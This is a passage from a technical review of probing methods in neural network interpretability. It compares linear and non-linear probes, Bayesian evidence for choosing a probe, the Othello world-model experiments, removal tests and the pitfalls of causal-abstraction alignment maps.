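The scores are AUROC, with margins of about ±0.01. The smallest model scores highest with the linear probe and lowest with the other two. The linear scores are nearly tied, so they are weak evidence that the smallest model does best with that probe. With the quadratic probe, the smallest model scores 0.074 lower than the largest, a difference well outside the margin that someone who used only the linear probe would have missed.

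### Choosing a probe by Bayesian evidence

If different probes can rank encoders differently, a researcher needs some reason to prefer one. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, propose to let the data decide. They treat an encoder and a kind of probe as a single model and calculate its evidence, the probability it gives to the observed labels before any training:

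evidence = average, over all probe weights, of the probability of the labels given those weights

The average counts each set of weights according to a prior distribution, which describes how plausible the weights are before the labels are seen. A probe family gives the observed labels a low probability if it is too simple, because none of its members fits them, or if it is too flexible, because it spreads probability over many other possible labelings.

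In the two-bit example, there are 16 ways to label the four combinations with yes or no, and a linear boundary can produce 14 of them. Suppose a linear family gives each of its 14 labelings equal probability and a flexible family does the same for all 16. If the property is the first bit, the evidence is higher for the linear family (1/14) than for the flexible one (1/16). If the property is whether the bits differ, the evidence is 0 for the linear family and 1/16 for the flexible one.

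Immer and colleagues choose the best probe for each encoder and score the encoder by the evidence for that pair. Their candidates were linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, with a range of penalties on large weights. For the encoders in the two-bit example, this method would rank A above B, as the MLP does. The labels for A take at most log₂ 16, or 4 bits, to encode in total, however many examples there are, while those for B take at least 0.47 bits each on average.

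Immer and colleagues applied the method to 28 tasks. On tasks about words and grammatical links in six languages, the evidence seldom favoured a linear probe, except when the vectors were pure noise. It always favoured linear probes on two tasks about whole passages, BoolQ (a set of yes-or-no questions) and RTE (which asks whether one text follows from another). This is hardly a success for linear probes, because on both tasks the evidence for the real encoders was little higher than for noise. Immer and colleagues suspect that the probes mostly ignored the vectors and predicted the more common answer.

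The method also changed how encoders compare. FastText had higher evidence than a multilingual BERT for verb tense, and for every word-level task in Turkish, where words are built from many regular parts that fastText can detect. BERT was better for labeling grammatical links in all six languages. Linear probes also overfit when the penalty on large weights was weak, doing much better on training data than on test data for German part-of-speech tags.

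Immer and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid results in which random encoders match trained ones. Their test of this is too easy because their random representation is new noise for each occurrence of a word, so the word cannot be identified from it. The untrained encoders that did well in Zhang and Bowman's experiments preserved information about each word and its neighbours. A fixed random vector for each word is closer to that case, but it still lacks information about the neighbours.

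The researcher still has to choose the candidate probes and the prior over their weights in this approach. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points to another limit, which is that the evidence reduces an encoder's suitability for a task to one number and gives no way to test explanations of where that suitability comes from. The number is still useful for choosing between a linear probe and an MLP because it compares them on the same data. It penalizes needless flexibility, but favours the linear probe only when the labels can be predicted well without the MLP's extra flexibility.

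### Choosing a probe by invariance

Lee and Kondor's argument from changes of coordinates, introduced in the opening section, does not depend on the task. They consider two networks that give identical output scores for every input and whose final vectors have the same number of coordinates. They prove that if the vectors vary in every direction and the output layer uses every direction, one network's final vectors are the other's multiplied by an invertible matrix, plus a constant shift if the output layer has constants.

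An MLP can compensate for any such change of coordinates by adjusting the weights of its first layer, which computes weighted sums. MLPs are excluded because they fail Lee and Kondor's requirement that a family be shallow, with every probe built from the same finite set of functions.

A single coordinate *x* shows why only polynomials can be shallow in this sense and also absorb such changes. Weighted sums of 1, *x* and *x*² can reproduce any shifted version of *x*², because (*x* − *c*)² = *x*² − 2*cx* + *c*². The same is not true of the ReLU function *g*, because *g*(*x*), *g*(*x* − 1), *g*(*x* − 2) and so on each bend at a different point, and no finite set of functions can produce all of them by weighted sums.

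The theorem allows polynomials of any degree, and Lee and Kondor's experiments show that each higher degree can distinguish labels that lower degrees cannot. They placed 2*N* points evenly around a circle with alternating labels, for *N* from 2 to 8. Polynomials of degree *N* − 1 did no better than chance, while those of degree *N* were right at least 98.5% of the time.

Practical results support linear probes more than the theorem does. Lee and Kondor retrained several probes on Pythia-70M after each of 20 random changes of coordinates. The standard deviation of the AUROC was 0.0008 for the linear probe, 0.0040 for a full degree-2 probe and 0.188 for an MLP. The MLP family is unaffected by a change of coordinates, so its instability must come from training, which starts from random weights and can end in a poor solution. Full degree-2 probes also take much longer to train. For vectors of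 512 coordinates, one had 131,841 weights and took 44 minutes, while a linear probe took 38 seconds and was just as good at telling singular from plural words (91.9% against 91.7%).

Lee and Kondor's strongest evidence for degree 2 comes from another experiment on subject–verb agreement. They trained 30 linear probes for simple properties such as number and tense, applied them to a subject and a verb, and gave the resulting 60 scores to a final probe. A linear final probe reached an AUROC of 0.733 to 0.755 on the three Pythia models. Adding a single product of two weighted sums raised this to between 0.901 and 0.955. A full degree-2 probe overfitted and reached only 0.819 to 0.872.

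The higher scores do not show that Pythia represents agreement. Lee and Kondor took each subject and verb from different sentences so that the probes could not use the identity of the sentence. Pythia never processed the two words together, so it cannot have computed whether they agree. It stored whether each word was singular or plural, and the final probe compared them. This is a clear real example of a more powerful probe scoring much higher by computing the property itself.

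The invariance argument also applies only to the final layer. Earlier layers feed into attention and further non-linear functions, and Lee and Kondor say that those layers may have different symmetries, which could allow richer families of probes. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) suggests measuring how much information a component could use with a probe that has the same architecture as that component. This means using a linear probe for a final layer that feeds a linear output, and an attention or MLP probe for a layer that feeds an attention mechanism or an MLP.

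## Known encodings and interventions: does the network use what a deeper probe finds

Hupkes and colleagues preferred linear probes because a non-linear one might infer features that the network never uses. Probing scores alone cannot test this, because they describe the vector and not what later layers do with it. A test needs either a network whose encoding researchers already know, or an experiment that changes the encoding and checks whether the output changes. Studies of both kinds now exist, and they have found properties that a linear probe detects but the network ignores, as well as properties that the network uses but a linear probe misses.

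### Parse trees stored as squared lengths

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether a network stores a word's depth in the parse tree as a length. Their structural probe multiplies the word's vector *h* by a learned matrix *B* and predicts:

depth = ‖*Bh*‖² = (*b*₁·*h*)² + … + (*b*ₖ·*h*)²

Here *b*₁ to *b*ₖ are the rows of *B*. A companion probe uses the squared length of *B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ) to predict how many steps apart two words are in the tree. Hewitt and Manning found such matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines.

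The map *B* is linear, but squaring makes the prediction a degree-2 polynomial, so this probe is not linear in Lee and Kondor's terms. Suppose the words at depth 1 have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the words at depth 4 have vectors twice as long. The squared length gives the depth exactly, but a linear probe fails, as it does on the concentric rings in the opening section. Real vectors are less symmetric, so a linear probe may pick up part of the pattern.

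In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) replaced the structural probe's linear map with non-linear ones without adding parameters. A version based on a radial basis function beat the original in all six languages they tested. They concluded that BERT stores at least part of its syntactic information non-linearly, and pointed out that the radial basis function resembles the function in BERT's attention layers. If this resemblance matters, BERT could use the information this probe finds, but a higher probing score does not show that BERT uses it.

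This is only loosely relevant to the tree depth task of Conneau and colleagues, because their probes received one vector for the whole sentence instead of one for each word. BiLSTM-max may not preserve the squared length of any word vector when it combines them. The two studies also use different kinds of tree. The structural probe shows that depth can be encoded non-linearly, which makes an MLP a reasonable choice for the task, but it doesn't explain the MLP's gain.

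### The Othello board

The best-documented dispute over a non-linear code concerns a model trained on the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model on lists of moves from 20 million random but legal games. The model received only the names of the squares played, with no board and no rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorized games cannot explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% after they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

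Li and colleagues then probed for the state of each square (black, white or empty). At the seventh layer, a linear probe was right 77.8% of the time and an MLP 98.3%. For the same network with random weights, the scores were 71.3% and 73.8%. The MLP outscored the linear probe by 20.5 points on the trained network and 2.5 on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board is non-linear "in an essential way".

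They tested whether the model uses this information by editing its vectors. To turn a white disc black, they adjusted the vector step by step until the MLP probe classified the disc as black, let the next layer run, and repeated the edit at each later layer. They compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. The predictions contained 2.68 errors on average without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors, down from 2.59).

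So a deeper probe found something that a linear probe with the same labels had largely missed, and the network used it. This contradicts the strong form of the argument for linear probes. The risk that Hupkes and colleagues described is still real, as Lee and Kondor's agreement experiment showed, but when a linear probe fails to find a property, that is not evidence that the network ignores it.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned the conclusion about the form of the code in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They probed the same model but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, instead of black or white. The table gives accuracy in percent at four of the eight points in the network where they probed.

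| Probe and labels | First | Second | Fourth | Seventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| MLP, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 96.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

The linear probe with the new labels beats the MLP with the old ones everywhere, for the same reason as in the agreement example from the opening section. Let *m* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when *m* and *t* are equal. If the vector stores both linearly, only the MLP can combine them to determine whether the disc is black.

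The old linear scores fit this account. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether someone has played there, which a linear probe can easily read. According to Li and colleagues, about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that identified all of these and guessed the colour of each disc at random would score about 76.5%, close to what both studies found.

Garg repeated the comparison in 2026 and also tested an MLP on the relative labels, a result missing from Nanda and colleagues' table. With black and white labels, the linear probe scored 0.745 and the MLP 0.892. With relative labels, they scored 0.986 and 0.985. Relabelling the discs removed the MLP's advantage, even though the encoder and its vectors stayed the same.

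A probe gain can therefore depend on how the researcher defined the property. The untrained-encoder control shows that most of the 20.5 points come from something the network learned, but it cannot show whether the network stored disc colours non-linearly or stored two other facts linearly. The French encoder's gain on coordination inversion raises the same question. Perhaps the encoder stores several facts about each clause linearly and only the MLP combines them. Testing this would require a good guess about what those facts are.

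Nanda and colleagues also edited the model by adding the linear probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the vector at each layer. This left 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner, compared with 0.12 for the MLP-based method, and 0.02 when they erased a disc, compared with 0.11. However, these edits don't show which labels the network uses, because turning a white disc black also switches it between "mine" and "yours", in a direction that depends on whose turn it is. Better evidence for the relative labels is that some attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier moves, attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

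Even a successful linear probe may give an incomplete picture. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, note that the linear probes for this board amount to 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Their alternative learns one vector *r* for each square, one vector *f* for each state, and a linear map *M* that turns the network's vector into a matrix:

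score of a square and state = *r*ᵀ *M*(*h*) *f*

For any given square and state, this is still a weighted sum of the coordinates of *h*, so the probe is no more powerful than a linear one. It has fewer parameters (56,582 compared with 98,304), yet its accuracy also reached 99%, and edits based on it left almost no errors. Researchers could recover the separately trained linear directions almost exactly from its parameters. In this case, they learned more about the encoding by giving the probe the structure of the board than by adding layers.

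### Features that are not single directions

Some other features have no known relabelling that turns their encoding into a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They edited these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models solved problems such as which day comes two days after Monday. The results gave evidence that the models use the circles to compute their answers. A linear probe could succeed on such a circle without showing that the feature needs two dimensions.

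In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) describe a code that a linear probe misses. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence, and the networks stored each item at a different scale instead of in a different direction. Suppose, for simplicity, that a network stores two items on one axis, the first as ±1 and the second as ±0.1. The four possible totals are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1. The second item is negative, positive, negative and positive respectively, so no single threshold can separate its two values. Csordás and colleagues confirmed the code by editing items at the appropriate scale. Larger networks also had linear representations, but the smallest used only this code, which a rule of using only linear probes would exclude.

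### Testing separability without a classifier

*DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) describes a way to check whether a linear boundary exists before choosing a probe, without training a classifier. The method starts with every training example as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters that have the same label. It rejects a merger if the new cluster's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all its points, would overlap the hull of a cluster with a different label. If the process ends with one cluster per label, a linear boundary can separate any two labels. If a label ends up in several clusters, at least one boundary must be nonlinear.

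Zhou and Srikumar applied this to five language tasks and five encoders, and found one cluster per label in 24 of the 25 combinations. They also trained 21 classifiers on each combination, from logistic regression to MLPs with two hidden layers. A linear classifier had the best test accuracy in only seven combinations. Linear separability in the training data is therefore a poor guide to which probe will do best on new examples.

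The result for labelling the role of a preposition may also be weak evidence about the code. That task has 4,282 training examples and 46 labels, so an average pair of labels has about 186 examples. The vectors have at least 768 coordinates, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can divide 186 points into any two groups, even random ones, unless the points line up in an unusual way. The part-of-speech result is more informative because an average pair of labels there has nearly 2,000 examples.

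The one exception is part of speech on a large version of the language model RoBERTa, with 1,487 clusters for 17 labels. A linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of the 16,860 training words, all but about five, even though so many clusters would suggest a highly non-linear code. Evidently, a few words can keep many clusters from merging, so the number of clusters is a poor measure of how non-linear a code is.

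The method also ranks encoders by giving each test example the label of the closest cluster. Calculated from the published scores, the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the one from the best trained classifiers is 0.9 for part of speech but only 0.6 for the semantic relation between two nouns. These figures are rough because there are only five encoders, but they do not suggest that doing without a trained classifier makes rankings independent of the method. It does avoid the noise from random starting weights, which made ten otherwise identical runs of an MLP on the preposition task vary by up to 7.9 points.

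### Removing what a probe finds

An edit like those in Othello tests whether changing a property changes the output. A removal test asks instead whether the network does worse without it. With a linear probe for a two-class property, the simplest version takes the probe's direction *w*, scaled to length 1, and subtracts the vector's component along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*

To test whether a network uses a property, researchers train a linear probe for it and remove the direction the probe uses from the network's vectors. The probe then gives every vector the same score. Other directions may still carry the property, so researchers train a new linear probe on the altered vectors and repeat the removal until linear probes do no better than chance. They then put the altered vectors back into the network and measure how its outputs change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) did this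 with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* and found that a property's probing score was not correlated with how much its removal affected BERT's predictions.

Networks can also store a property they don't need for their task. Belinkov describes 2021 experiments in which he, Ravichander and Hovy built training sets where every example had the same value of a linguistic property, so the property could not help a network with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the network's vectors. Other evidence better supports the idea that ease of extraction matters. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which properties with shorter description lengths were more likely to guide a model's predictions.

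Removal tests can miss information that a network uses. The procedure above removes only what linear probes can detect, so later layers may still use a non-linear trace, as the decision trees did in the study of chemistry models. A network may also have another way to get the same answer. In the second half of an Othello game, the model often reached the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where linear probes could decode the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has simpler rules for full boards. Editing the board information inside the model still changed its moves in those positions, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. If they had removed that information instead, the simpler rules might have hidden the loss.

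Later layers can undo an intervention. In an example from Li and colleagues, the model restored an edited disc to its original colour one layer later, and the edit persisted only when they repeated it at further layers. An intervention with no effect is therefore weaker evidence than one that changes the output as predicted.

Linear probes are more convenient for these tests because they supply a direction that researchers can add or subtract in one step. An MLP supplies no single direction, so Li and colleagues had to search for each edited vector by gradient descent. This convenience does not mean that the network is more likely to use what a linear probe finds.

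### Non-linear maps can make any causal claim succeed

Interventions may seem to free researchers from the choice of probe, since the network's own output decides the result. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that the choice comes back in another form. They study causal abstraction, an approach that tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. One of their tasks uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out whether the person giving is the first or the second one named, then picks the other. The test has four steps:

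1. Run the network on a base sentence and on a source sentence, and take a vector from each.
2. Apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to both vectors. Some coordinates of the result are supposed to hold the algorithm's intermediate variable.
3. Replace those coordinates in the base sentence's result with the ones from the source sentence, and undo the map.
4. Let the network finish, and check whether it gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

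Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct answers. Researchers train the alignment map to maximize this accuracy, usually allowing only rotations and similar linear maps.

Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that each layer gives different inputs different vectors, that every layer has some vector leading to each possible output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. The proof works because each input has its own vector, so a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from its vector and make the swap produce a vector that leads to the desired answer. The argument for using the most powerful probe has the same problem.

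The experiments show that such maps can be learned. With non-linear maps, untrained Pythia language models reached 100% alignment accuracy on the sentence task. Early versions of a trained model came close to 100% long before the model could do the task. Two small Pythia models that never learned the task could also be aligned with the algorithm, though less accurately. With linear maps, a larger model's alignment accuracy approached 100% only near the end of training, roughly in step with its ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues find this pattern suggestive but say they cannot formally justify why it should favour linear maps.

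The choice of map also changed how layers compared. In one task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of number lists were alike, meaning that the lists matched in both pairs or differed in both. Linear maps worked much less well at the network's third layer than at its first, but with non-linear maps the difference disappeared. A researcher trying to locate the computation would reach different conclusions with the two kinds of map, just as different kinds of probe can rank layers differently.

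The non-linear map's accuracy was low, however, when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training. It had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable, much as a probe can memorize the labels of particular words. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map trained on some examples will work on new ones.

### Linear maps can mislead too

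In a follow-up, *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that allowing only linear maps isn't enough to solve this problem. A linear map can still combine a direction that only distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

Their main example is a rule that English does not have, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one. Suppose a network's vector has one coordinate for gender, −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", which no later layer uses. A second coordinate controls the verb, which is singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. Both nouns are singular, so both have −1 there. (The numbers are invented.) An alignment map rotates the vector by 45 degrees:

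*z*₁ = (gender + number)/√2

*z*₂ = (gender − number)/√2

"Man" has *z*₁ = −4/√2 and *z*₂ = −2/√2, and "woman" has *z*₁ = 2/√2. Replacing the *z*₁ of "man" with that of "woman" and rotating back changes the number coordinate to (2 + 2)/2 = 2, so the verb becomes plural. The opposite swap changes the number coordinate to −4, so the verb stays singular. The network therefore passes every test for a rule it does not follow. A linear probe would also detect gender perfectly from a coordinate that has no effect on anything.

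Sutter and colleagues also made a real model, Pythia-1B, appear to follow the false agreement rule, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They examined a more plausible claim as well, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by computing whether to carry a one. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and with their map it did. But when they removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.12%, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The drop of 0.3 points may be real, but the model does not depend on those dimensions for most carries, even though changing them could change the answer. Sutter and colleagues caution that the model may have compensated for the removal.

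They also compared the direction that separated the inputs with the direction that changed the output. The two were at right angles in both misleading cases, but lined up for ordinary agreement between a singular or plural subject and its verb. A right angle is a useful warning sign but not a rule, because unrelated directions need not be at right angles.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three safeguards: giving each variable of the algorithm its own separate part of the network, penalizing maps that assume away causal influences, and changing several variables at once. It acknowledges that these reduce the problem without eliminating it.

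This objection applies less to the Othello edits. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues trained their probes only to predict the board state, so training could not tailor a probe's direction to the moves the edits were meant to produce. The edits then had to produce the right set of legal moves on about a thousand different boards. A coincidental link between an unused direction and an unrelated one would be unlikely to do that for square after square, whether the probe was linear or an MLP.
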